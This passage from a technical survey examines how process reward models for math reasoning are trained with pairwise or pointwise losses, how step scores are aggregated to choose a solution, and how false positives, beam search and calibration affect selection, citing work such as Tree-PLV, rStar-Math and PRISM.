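*Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen et al., 2024) introduces Tree-PLV, a verifier trained on pairs of steps from a search tree. The policy proposes several next steps from a prefix, and each step's reward is its soft label from rollouts. The search then expands the highest-reward step in the same way. Two candidates after the same prefix form a pair if their rewards differ by at least 0.375.

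He and colleagues then extend each candidate to a full solution, using a completion that reached the right answer for the better step and one that failed for the worse step. If the two solutions diverge at step $d$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=d}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x, y^+_{1:i}) - r(x, y^-_{1:i})\big)$$

where $y^+_{1:i}$ and $y^-_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ steps of the good and bad solutions. Only the first term compares alternatives after the same prefix. If Beth's solutions diverge at the second line, that term compares 12 × 8 = 96 with 10 × 8 = 80, and the next compares 96 / 16 = 6 with 80 / 16 = 5, where the prefixes already differ. The difficulty of the question still cancels in both terms, but the earlier mistake cancels only in the first. This gives the verifier some of the information that pure step pairs lack, because it learns to score a sound division below its counterpart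 when it rests on a false premise. The final term compares two complete solutions, which is also what the verifier has to do in best-of-n selection.

The threshold of 0.375, or three rollouts out of eight, excludes many pairs whose success counts differ only by chance. If two candidates both have a 50% chance of success and each gets eight rollouts, their success counts differ 80% of the time but differ by three or more only 21% of the time. If the true chances are 75% and 25%, the better candidate leads by at least three 81% of the time, and the worse one leads by that much about 0.03% of the time. In He and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, accuracy rose with the threshold at first but fell when the threshold reached 0.5. They attribute the drop to the loss of comparisons between similar steps.

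*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses tree search, and generated millions of solutions to 747,000 maths problems over four rounds of training. Its method is meant to avoid naïve step-level score annotation and produces a process preference model (PPM), which is different from Li and Li's PQM. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the method uses Q-values from the search to pair high-Q steps with low-Q ones, then trains on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

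Converting Q-values into pairs can help because an estimate may be too noisy to serve as a target but still show which of two steps is better. With eight rollouts per step, regression may train the PRM to output 0.625 for one step and 0.5 for another, even though they differ by a single rollout. Pairs of steps with well-separated estimates are much more reliable, as the 81% and 0.03% figures show. Pairing also removes errors that affect both candidates. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, regression trains the PRM to give low scores to sound steps, whereas pairing mostly leaves those steps out because their estimates are almost equal.

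Regression can tolerate random errors, because they average out over a large dataset. Pairwise training discards the size of each gap and all the candidates in the middle, and it doesn't correct errors that affect only one candidate in a pair. In the earlier example of Beth's problem, a policy had an 80% chance of success after restating the question but only a 40% chance after sharing out one batch at a time, a sound method that it handled badly. If both are candidates for the first step, the gap of 0.40 exceeds He and colleagues' threshold, so training would favour the useless restatement over the sound method.

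### Pairs from annotations and later steps

Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by using human judgements. Their method, PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), pairs labelled steps from PRM800K that follow the same prefix, which yields about 26,000 pairs from 800,000 step labels. A prefix contributes pairs only if annotators judged alternative next steps and rated them differently, so pairwise training can leave unused many labels that a classifier would use.

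To get more pairs, Agrawal and colleagues use "temporal lookahead", which treats a later step of the same solution as a wrong choice for the current position. After Beth's question, for example, the correct next step is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, and the negative could be 96 / 16 = 6. The division is correct and relevant, but no earlier step has established that there are 96 cookies. This increases the dataset to about 220,000 pairs without new annotation. They considered taking wrong steps from other problems, but these are often too easy to reject because they are off topic.

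With these negatives, the labels mix steps that are wrong with steps that come too early, so a low score can mean either. A PRM trained this way may penalise a strong solver for reasonably combining two lines into one, even when the result is correct. Penalising skipped steps may help when checking whether each line follows from the text before it, but the benefit for finding a correct answer is less clear.

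PRISM also orders its training pairs by difficulty. The original PRM scores both steps in each pair, and training starts with pairs where the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher, then moves on to those with smaller margins. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs where the incorrect step scores higher because they consider these comparisons too hard to learn reliably. Their main experiments use 12,000 and 132,000 pairs, so the selection seems to have removed more than half of the annotated pairs. Discarding pairs where the incorrect step scores higher is an odd choice for a method meant to stop PRMs from over-crediting errors, because those pairs are the clearest examples of that problem.

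*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) gets pairs from an automatic verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate step. The pairwise loss trains a lightweight scorer to rank accepted candidates above rejected ones, so that the system can use the more compute-intensive verifier on the most promising candidates. The lack of a common scale matters little here, because the scorer only orders candidates at one point in the solution and the verifier still makes the decision. Accept-or-reject labels cannot rank one accepted step above another, so Qu optionally adds a second loss based on the number of steps remaining.

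### The centre and the margin

Agrawal and colleagues argue that cross-entropy wastes effort on the level of the scores. They start from a form of reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for moving away from its initial version $\pi_0$. With penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy $\pi^*$ for a single step satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a^+\mid s)}{\pi^*(a^-\mid s)} = \frac{\pi_0(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)}{\beta}\right)$$

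Only the difference between the two scores affects the policy's preference.

They then describe each pair by its centre and its margin. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the scores of the correct and incorrect steps, now as probabilities between 0 and 1. The centre is $c = (p^+ + p^-)/2$ and the margin is $m = p^+ - p^-$, so $p^+ = c + m/2$ and $p^- = c - m/2$. The two losses become

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log\!\left(c+\frac{m}{2}\right)-\log\!\left(1-c+\frac{m}{2}\right) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma(m)$$

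The pairwise loss does not contain $c$, so its derivative with respect to the centre is zero. For cross-entropy the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial c} = -\frac{1}{c+m/2}+\frac{1}{1-c+m/2}$$

which is zero only at $c = 0.5$. In Agrawal and colleagues' earlier example, where the correct step scores 0.85 and the incorrect one 0.80, the centre is 0.825 and the margin 0.05.

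| | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| Derivative with respect to the centre | 3.82 | 0 |
| Derivative with respect to the margin | −3.09 | −0.49 |

Cross-entropy strongly lowers the midpoint of the two scores, so it could also lower the correct step's score. The pairwise loss only increases the correct step's score relative to the incorrect step's. If the correct step scored 0.40 and the incorrect one 0.45, the pairwise loss would directly push the scores toward the reverse order.

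The last row of the table complicates this argument, because cross-entropy also widens the margin, and pushes it more strongly than the pairwise loss does. The absolute sizes matter less than they seem to, since a developer can change the learning rate. The centre also matters to anyone who uses a threshold. With the centre at 0.825, the margin cannot exceed 0.35, because the correct step cannot score above 1. Even at that margin, the incorrect step would score 0.65. It can fall below a threshold of 0.5 only if the centre falls too, and cross-entropy pushes the centre down directly.

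Agrawal and colleagues' main measure, the false-positive rate, depends on a threshold, so a method can lower it either by separating correct steps from incorrect ones better or by lowering all the scores.

### Tests against pointwise training

He et al. compared Tree-PLV with majority voting and with Math-Shepherd, whose verifier they trained with cross-entropy. They also trained a verifier on pairs from Self-Explore, which finds the first error in a solution and samples a correct continuation from the steps before it. Each verifier chose among 64 solutions per problem. The cells give accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH500.

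| Policy | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Self-Explore pairs | Tree-PLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.0 / 4.0 | 58.3 / 6.0 | 51.4 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 14.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 54.5 / 3.4 | 68.0 / 6.6 | 65.7 / 9.6 | 76.1 / 18.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 / 17.0 | 74.9 / 21.2 | 72.2 / 20.0 | 82.8 / 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MetaMATH | 83.6 / 35.0 | 87.1 / 35.4 | 86.1 / 34.8 | 87.7 / 37.2 |
| WizardMath-7B | 88.9 / 38.8 | 89.2 / 39.8 | 88.9 / 39.6 | 90.1 / 40.2 |

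Tree-PLV wins every comparison, although it was trained only on GSM8K problems and on less than a quarter as much data as Math-Shepherd. The gains are large for the three general-purpose policies and small for the two specialised in mathematics. On MATH500 with WizardMath, Tree-PLV leads Math-Shepherd by 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500.

Training on pairs does not seem to explain Tree-PLV's advantage over Math-Shepherd by itself, because the Self-Explore verifier also trains on pairs and does worse than Math-Shepherd on GSM8K with all five policies. The choice of pairs seems to matter at least as much as using them. Tree-PLV also differs from Math-Shepherd in its tree search and in taking a solution's score from the final token. In a further experiment, verifiers trained on token-level, step-level and solution-level preferences all beat a classifier of whole solutions, and the step-level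 verifier did best. A step-level classifier trained on the same search trees would have been a more direct comparison.

On commonsense questions with Mistral-7B, Tree-PLV beat majority voting by 4.9 points on CSQA, a multiple-choice test (73.0% against 68.1%), but by only 0.4 points on StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions (83.3% against 82.9%). The verifier was clearly worse when He and colleagues built the tree using rewards from the model's own evaluations of its steps instead of from rollouts.

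rStar-Math's headline result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH. This covers retraining of the policy, tree search at test time and the preference model together, so it says little about the loss. Lee and colleagues cite an ablation in which Guan and colleagues' pairwise training gave higher accuracy than regression on Q-values. That supports the argument about noisy estimates, but regression on Q-values is a different alternative from cross-entropy on correctness labels.

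The most direct test comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on identical steps with either a pointwise or a pairwise loss. Its false-positive rate on PRMBench, the share of roughly 13,100 incorrect steps that it accepted, fell from 69.3% (9,109 steps) to 67.3% (8,836) with the pointwise loss and 61.8% (8,112) with the pairwise loss. The difference between the losses is too large to be sampling error in the test set, though another training run might give a somewhat different gap.

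With lookahead pairs and the curriculum added, the rate fell to 47.1%, but rejections of correct steps rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The next table includes the same rough estimate of separation, in standard deviations, as the earlier comparison of PRMs.

| Further training | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Estimated separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.18 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 92.4% | 38.9% | 1.15 |
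| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs, with curriculum | 92.8% | 39.4% | 1.19 |
| Pointwise, 132,000 pairs with lookahead | 94.0% | 33.5% | 1.13 |
| Full PRISM recipe | 87.3% | 52.9% | 1.21 |

The separation barely changes. On this estimate, raising the original PRM's threshold until it accepted 87.3% of correct steps would make it reject about 51% of incorrect ones, almost as many as PRISM. Most of the reported improvement therefore looks like a general lowering of scores. The same recipe applied to ReasonEval-7B reduced the false-positive rate from 78.8% to 61.7%, while the estimated separation fell from 0.90 to 0.80. However, Agrawal and colleagues plot error rates across many thresholds for the Qwen model and report a better trade-off for PRISM. These curves are better evidence than an estimate from one threshold, so some gain in separation is likely, but it is probably much smaller than the drop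 from 69.3% to 47.1% suggests.

With the full recipe, the overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. The soundness score was unchanged at 71.0, while simplicity rose from 52.1 to 59.7. Within simplicity, the largest gain was on circular logic, from 55.0 to 66.0. The lookahead negatives may explain this gain, since a step that states a later result before anything supports it resembles circular reasoning.

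The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. Each arrow in the table goes from the original PRM's result to its result after PRISM's third curriculum round. The published table appears to swap two columns in the Omni-MATH row, and the table here corrects this.

| Test set | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 → 73.4 | 96.4 → 93.8 | 81.8 → 82.4 |
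| MATH | 67.0 → 72.6 | 91.1 → 82.0 | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 → 58.5 | 85.5 → 72.6 | 66.7 → 64.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.8 → 57.8 | 83.4 → 72.6 | 66.1 → 64.8 |

PRISM locates a few more errors on every set but rejects many more correct solutions on the harder ones. Agrawal and colleagues consider this tradeoff acceptable because they expect false positives to do more damage than false negatives when a PRM guides a policy or selects answers.

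Tests of that expectation gave encouraging but uneven results. The reported gains were up to 22% in guided search and 33% in best-of-n, with the MATH500 part based on 100 problems and a vote weighted by PRM scores. When each PRM was used as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PRISM led to 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for the original PRM. The policy trained with PRISM did slightly worse on two other benchmarks, Minerva and Olympiad.

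Agrawal and colleagues also state a theorem that pairwise training gives a false-positive rate no higher than cross-entropy at any fixed rate of accepting correct steps. The proof assumes that, compared with cross-entropy, pairwise training raises the score of every correct step by some amount $\delta$ and lowers the score of every incorrect step by the same amount. The theorem follows immediately because this assumption already widens the gap between correct and incorrect steps by $2\delta$ everywhere, so the proof assumes the result it is meant to establish.

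They justify the shift with a plot of scores for incorrect steps only. The full recipe accepted 87.3% of correct steps, compared with 94.0% after pointwise training on the enlarged dataset. If the scores of correct steps had also risen, the PRM would have accepted more of them at the same threshold.

### When pairwise losses provably help

Pairwise losses may produce better rankings because a pointwise loss can give the same score to models that order the options differently. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, give an example from optimisation, restated here so that higher values are better. Four options have true values of 0, 5, −2 and 3. One model predicts 0, −1, 1 and 0, and another predicts 0, 11, −5 and 6. Both have a total squared error of 54, but only the second ranks the best option first. A pairwise loss that compares the best option with each of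 the others is 4 for the first model and 0 for the second.

This shows that the two losses can rank imperfect models differently, but not which loss trains better models. Lee and colleagues study that question for squared losses. In their setting, a learner observes several actions in each of many contexts, with a numerical reward for each action. For a PRM, a context would be a prefix and an action a candidate next step. The pointwise method fits each reward, and the pairwise method fits the differences between rewards in the same context.

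Their main assumption is that the true reward has two parts:

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x)$$

The learner's function class must contain $f^*$, which determines the order of the actions, but it need not contain $b^*$, which can be any function of the context. In a PRM, $b^*$ could be the difficulty of the question.

An example shows how $b^*$ can cause errors in the pointwise method. Suppose a PRM can distinguish steps that show their working from steps that skip it, but can't detect difficulty. The policy generates four candidate steps for an easy question and four for a hard one.

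| Question | Steps that show working | Steps that skip working |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 step, value 0.9 | 3 steps, value 0.7 |
| Hard | 3 steps, value 0.3 | 1 step, value 0.1 |
| Average over all steps | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Showing the working is better by 0.2 on both questions. But the policy skips the working more often on the easy question, so the pointwise method scores skipping higher. The pairwise method compares steps only within a question, so it recovers the difference of 0.2. If the PRM could distinguish the easy question from the hard one, the pointwise method would also rank the steps correctly.

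For a finite class of functions, Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error in predicted differences between actions. Let $N_x$ be the number of contexts and $N$ the total number of observed actions. Leaving out constants and a factor that grows slowly with the size of the class, the bounds are

$$\text{pointwise: } \varepsilon + \frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{pairwise: } \frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}$$

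Here $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best function in the class, $F$ is the largest score any function in the class can give, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The pointwise bound contains $\varepsilon$ even if all of that error comes from $b^*$, and more data does not remove it, whereas the pairwise bound has no such term. The pairwise bound also divides $FR$ by the number of actions instead of contexts, which helps when context effects make rewards much larger than the differences between actions.

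Upper bounds alone cannot prove that the pointwise method is worse, because its true error could be lower than its bound. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a case where the pointwise method keeps choosing inferior actions, while the pairwise method chooses the best one with probability approaching 1 as the number of contexts grows.

For linear models, neither method is always better. If the model can represent the whole reward, including $b^*$, subtracting rewards removes no bias and may discard useful information. One of Lee and colleagues' examples has a single context and two actions, one of which appears with probability $p$. At $p = 0.01$, two samples differ only about 2% of the time, so most pairs carry no information about which action is better. One term in the pairwise bound is then about 13 times as large as its pointwise counterpart, although that term shrinks quickly with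 more data. A second example favors the pairwise method by adding a feature that appears only in rare contexts and is the same for every action, so only the pointwise method has to estimate its effect.

PRM training can resemble either example. On an easy question where 95% of next steps are correct, two sampled steps have different labels only 9.5% of the time, so training on pairs uses the data inefficiently. On a mixture of easy and hard questions, a model that estimates difficulty poorly may benefit from pairwise comparisons, which cancel difficulty out. But this requires difficulty to shift the scores of all candidates by the same amount. Success probabilities do not quite fit this assumption, because when the policy almost always succeeds, a good step can have only a slightly higher probability than a bad one. Logits may fit it better.

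Lee and colleagues' experiments show the same trade-off. In simulations without a context effect, the pointwise method did better at every non-zero frequency of contrasting actions they tested. As they increased the context effect, the pairwise method overtook it. They also trained linear scorers on fixed representations from a language model, using 800 prompts and rewards from three existing reward models. The pairwise method chose significantly better responses for all three once there were at least 64 labelled responses per prompt. With 512 responses, it reduced the average shortfall from the best available reward by 10% to 24%. Few PRM datasets have close to 64 alternatives for each step.

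The theorems cover squared losses on reward differences. They do not cover the Bradley-Terry loss, which Tree-PLV, rStar-Math and PRISM use. Lee and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry case and the choice of pairs as open problems. In one maths experiment that the theory does not cover, they found that tree search reached more correct final answers when guided by a scorer trained on binary preferences than by one trained with pointwise regression.

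## From step scores to a chosen solution

An aggregation rule turns step scores into one score per solution. Changing the rule can change which solution is chosen, even if the step scores stay the same. The rule also determines which properties of the scores matter, so one that works well with one training objective may work badly with another.

### Aggregation rules

Suppose a PRM scores two solutions to the same question. Solution A has four steps, each with a score of 0.9. Solution B has two steps, with scores of 0.99 and 0.7.

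| Rule | Score of a solution | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | its lowest step score | 0.900 | 0.700 | A |
| Product | all its step scores multiplied | 0.656 | 0.693 | B |
| Geometric mean | the product's $H$-th root, for $H$ steps | 0.900 | 0.832 | A |
| Mean | the average of its step scores | 0.900 | 0.845 | A |
| Last step | the score of its final step | 0.900 | 0.700 | A |

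The product is the right rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is correct. But under the first-error convention, a step's score is already the probability that every step so far is correct. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of error per step, the first four scores were 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. For a four-step solution, the last score, 0.66, is the chance that it contains no error, while the product, 0.35, counts the first step's risk of error four times. The last score is also the natural choice for Q-values, because by then the solution has its final answer. However, using only the last score means relying on a single noisy estimate.

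In practice, the rules for combining step scores often perform about equally well. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compared the last step's score with the product of the step scores in best-of-8 selection for four policies, and the average accuracies differed by at most one point. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on reasoning about images, found that the geometric mean was best or nearly best, but simpler rules, such as the share of steps with a positive score, gave similar results.

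Score-weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Each solution's score still comes from one of the rules above. *SCAN* (2025) tried weights based on the minimum step score and on the last step's score, and found that voting did better than picking the solution with the highest minimum. In Beth's cookie problem, suppose three solutions end in 5, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one ends in 6, with a score of 0.95. Best-of-n returns the correct answer, 6, but the weighted vote returns 5, by 1.3 to 0.95.

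### Rescaled scores

If a function $f$ is increasing, then

$$\min_t f(p_t) = f\big(\min_t p_t\big)$$

so applying $f$ to every step score leaves the minimum's choice of solution unchanged. The same is true of the last step. Products, means and votes have no such protection:

- **Product.** Doubling every logit turns 0.9 into 0.988, 0.99 into 0.9999 and 0.7 into 0.845. The product is then 0.952 for A and 0.845 for B, so the winner changes from B to A.
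- **Mean.** Averaging logits instead of probabilities gives 2.20 for A and 2.72 for B, so the winner changes from A to B.
- **Weighted vote.** Lowering every logit by 2 reduces the three votes for 5 to a total of 0.28, while the single vote for 6 still counts 0.72. The vote now returns 6.

Training objectives rescale scores in similar ways. With a margin of 4, Li and Li's ranking loss has an ideal score of 2.08 for a single step that is 90% likely to be labelled "correct", and −2.00 for one that is 50% likely. The sigmoid turns these into 0.89 and 0.12, where cross-entropy would give 0.90 and 0.50. With the cross-entropy scores, the product narrowly favours a one-step solution that is 50% likely to be correct over a seven-step solution whose steps are each 90% likely to be correct, by 0.50 to 0.48. If the one-step values hold for every step, the margin-trained scores favour the long solution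 by 0.44 to 0.12. Both PRMs order the individual steps identically, so the minimum would select the long solution in either case.

A purely pairwise loss creates a harder problem because it leaves a separate constant undetermined for each prefix. Unlike a single rescaling of all the scores, these constants can differ between prefixes, so they can change which solution wins under any rule, including the minimum. He et al. avoid much of the problem by also training on pairs of complete solutions and then using only the final score.

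### Solution length

Since step scores are usually below 1, the product falls with every added step. If the other scores stay at 0.9, deleting one of solution A's four steps raises the product from 0.656 to 0.729, enough to beat solution B, although the reasoning now has a gap. The minimum and both means stay at 0.9.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this with real PRMs. Zheng took pools of 32 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH500, deleted a step from one solution, scored the shortened version, and checked whether the winner changed when it replaced another candidate in the pool. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two test sets, the winner changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers document the product as their rule, the difference was only one to two points,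 which could be chance.

The unedited pools suggest that the choice of rule has little effect on final answers. With the same scores from the Qwen model, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH500 problems. But each rule gave 447 correct answers on GSM8K, and on MATH500 the product gave 372 and the geometric mean 369. In most cases where the rules selected different solutions, both solutions had the right answer. The choice of rule therefore matters more for reading the reasoning or training on it than for getting the answer.

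### The false-positive ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues derive a limit on best-of-n for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct and $a$ the false-positive rate, here the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. Assume for now that it accepts every correct solution. The share of all solutions that it accepts is

$$q = p + (1-p)\,a$$

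Accepted solutions all have the same score, so the selection among them is random. The chance that the selected one is correct is therefore the share of accepted solutions that are correct:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, this is $0.30/0.44 \approx 0.68$. More samples only make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which has probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With eight samples that probability is already 99%, so drawing a thousand would add almost nothing. The ceiling is much lower on hard questions:

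| Share of correct solutions | $a = 0.2$ | $a = 0.05$ | $a = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives cap accuracy, whereas false negatives (correct solutions that the verifier rejects) only slow down the approach to the cap. The second half of this conclusion holds only if there are no false positives at all. If the verifier rejects a share $b$ of correct solutions, the ceiling becomes

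$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}$$

With $b = 0.5$ in the same example, it drops from 0.68 to 0.52. It depends on the ratio of $a$ to $1-b$, so a method that reduces false positives by rejecting more of everything may gain little.

PRISM's results on PRMBench can illustrate this if we treat its error rates for steps as error rates for solutions. With $p = 0.3$, its lower false-positive rate and higher false-negative rate would together raise the ceiling from 0.37 to 0.44. By the rough estimate given earlier, a stricter threshold on the original PRM would raise it to about 0.43.

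However, a PRM's acceptance rates for steps and for whole solutions can differ a lot. If a solution passes only when every step does, and the PRM's mistakes are independent, then the original PRM accepts three incorrect steps with probability $0.693^3 \approx 0.33$ and a correct six-step solution with probability $0.957^6 \approx 0.77$. When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, overrating one step also cannot raise the solution's score above a low score on another step.

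The ceiling also doesn't apply to voting, which Agrawal and colleagues used to select answers in their own best-of-n experiments. In the example with $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, 30% of all samples are accepted solutions with the right answer, and 14% are accepted solutions with a wrong answer. Even if all the wrong solutions gave the same answer, the right answer would win the vote almost every time with enough samples.

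### The highest-scoring solutions

Most PRMs give graded scores, which can separate one accepted solution from another. Selection then depends on the order among the few solutions at the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe this with a solution's rank $u$, the share of the policy's solutions to the question that score lower. If $g(u)$ is the accuracy of solutions at rank $u$, then

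$$\text{accuracy of best-of-}n = \int_0^1 g(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the derivative of $u^n$, the probability that all $n$ samples, and therefore the winner, rank below $u$. The winner of 64 samples comes from the top 1% of scores with probability $1-0.99^{64} \approx 0.47$, compared with 0.04 for the winner of four samples. A PRM that over-credits a rare kind of wrong solution may therefore look excellent when $n$ is small and fail when $n$ is large.

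An accept-or-reject verifier has a flat $g$ over the accepted solutions, at the ceiling of 0.68. A graded PRM does better if $g$ keeps rising towards the highest-scoring solutions. If $g$ falls among those solutions, more samples can reduce accuracy, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy can decline only if $g$ declines somewhere.

Which of these happens depends on the PRM's errors. If a score is the solution's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a very high score is good evidence of quality, and accuracy keeps improving. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high score is more likely to reflect an error, and accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random pick. Accuracy can even fall below that level if the errors are largest for bad solutions.

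Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response. They separately tested four reward models that saw both the question and the answer on GSM8K and MATH500, with 256 answers per problem, and found no statistically supported decline for any of them. All of these models scored whole responses, so the findings may not apply to PRMs. A measure of accuracy at the top predicted where limiting the number of samples would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well.

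The training losses differ in how strongly they push down incorrect steps that have high scores. Cross-entropy pushes slightly harder on an incorrect step at 0.99 than on one at 0.80. PRISM's pairwise loss appears to compare probabilities rather than logits, which multiplies the push by $p(1-p)$, so the most over-credited steps would get the least correction. In the earlier example, where the incorrect step scores 0.80 and the correct one 0.85, the push on the incorrect step is about 0.08. If both steps scored 0.99, it would be only 0.005. A Bradley-Terry loss on raw scores avoids this weakness because its push depends only on the gap between the two scores.

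### Beam search

Best-of-n selection uses the PRM's scores only after every solution is complete, so a mistaken score on an early step may not decide the outcome, especially if the rule uses only the last step. Beam search uses the scores at each step to choose which partial solutions to continue, and it does not return to the ones it drops. If a sound prefix falls just below the cut, the search loses every solution that would have started with it. The search can also keep a flawed prefix that scores highly and use its remaining samples to continue from a mistake.

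False negatives can therefore eliminate a sound solution path, not just delay the search. If the search keeps a given sound prefix with probability 0.95 at each of six steps, the whole path survives with probability 0.74. The loss is harmless when other sound prefixes remain in the beam, but on a hard question the beam may contain only one.

Beam search also has to compare prefixes, which best-of-n doesn't. When the beam holds several, their scores need a common scale, which a pairwise loss alone does not provide. Agrawal and colleagues argue that beam search is a harder test of a PRM than best-of-n and report that PRISM helps more with beam search, although the largest gain they claim is for best-of-n.

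### Scores that read as probabilities

When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores or the score of its last step, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the arbitrary scale of a PRM trained to rank doesn't affect which solution is chosen. Other uses need scores with a fixed meaning.

Step scores can be used to find errors by setting a threshold. For a well-fitted classifier, a score below 0.5 means that the step is more likely wrong than right. A ranking score has no natural cut-off, but labelled examples can be used to choose one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges a step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step, which cancels any constant added to all scores for the same question. For each model, it chooses the exact method and threshold that worked best on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

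Another is deciding when to stop sampling. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, use a standard formula for the number of samples that gives at least one correct solution with probability $C$:

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

If the true chance of success is 0.1 but the PRM's estimate is 0.5, the formula with $C = 0.99$ gives 7 samples when the question needs 44. A set of 7 samples contains a correct solution only 52% of the time. The same estimates determine how to divide a fixed budget among questions, which also requires scores that are comparable across questions.

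Training a PRM as a classifier doesn't guarantee that its scores are accurate probabilities. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to reward models. ECE sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed success rate in each bin. If a PRM gives 100 prefixes a score of 0.8 and the policy succeeds from only 50, the gap in that bin is 0.3. A low ECE doesn't show that a PRM can tell good steps from bad ones, because a model that always predicts the overall success rate has an ECE of zero.

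Ma and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B when its scores are used to predict each policy's success, before and after calibration. The table shows the results for three of the six policies.

| Policy | MATH500, before → after | AIME, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 → 0.08 | 0.57 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
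| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.77 → 0.42 |

AIME is a harder mathematics competition. Errors of 0.56 to 0.77 would make the scores useless for setting sample sizes. These errors are not entirely due to flaws in the PRM, because its developers trained it to assess whether steps are correct, not to predict whether a given policy will finish the solution.

### Calibration and uncertainty estimates

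Ma and colleagues leave the PRM unchanged and use success rates from rollouts to learn a map from its score and internal state to a distribution over the chance of success. Across all six policies, this reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. The AIME figure is the better test because the MATH500 evaluation includes data used to learn the map. When they used the calibrated estimates to set the number of samples, budgets varied widely across questions, whereas uncalibrated scores had led to the same budget for nearly every question. They still picked the winning solution by its uncalibrated score, so the method improved the decision about how much to sample. They note that it cannot repair a PRM that ranks poorly.

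*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* separates two causes of error. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the rollouts for the training labels, $\pi_2$ the policy that the PRM now has to judge, and $r$ the PRM's score for a prefix. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \big(r - q^{\pi_1}\big) + \big(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}\big)$$

where $q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success. If the score is 0.8 and the two policies succeed 70% and 40% of the time, then 0.1 of the total error of 0.4 comes from the PRM and 0.3 from the change of policy. In tests with a weak 2-billion-parameter policy, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

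The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, combines several PRMs. It gives more weight to those that best predict rollout results, then shifts weight towards those with lower scores. That shift penalizes disagreement by lowering the combined score by roughly the variance among the PRMs' predictions divided by a constant. The combined score cannot fall below the lowest individual prediction, so most of the error remains if all the PRMs learned from the same strong policy and overestimate a weaker one by the same amount.

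In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the PRM outputs a concentration $\kappa$ alongside the success probability $\mu$, and the standard deviation of its estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

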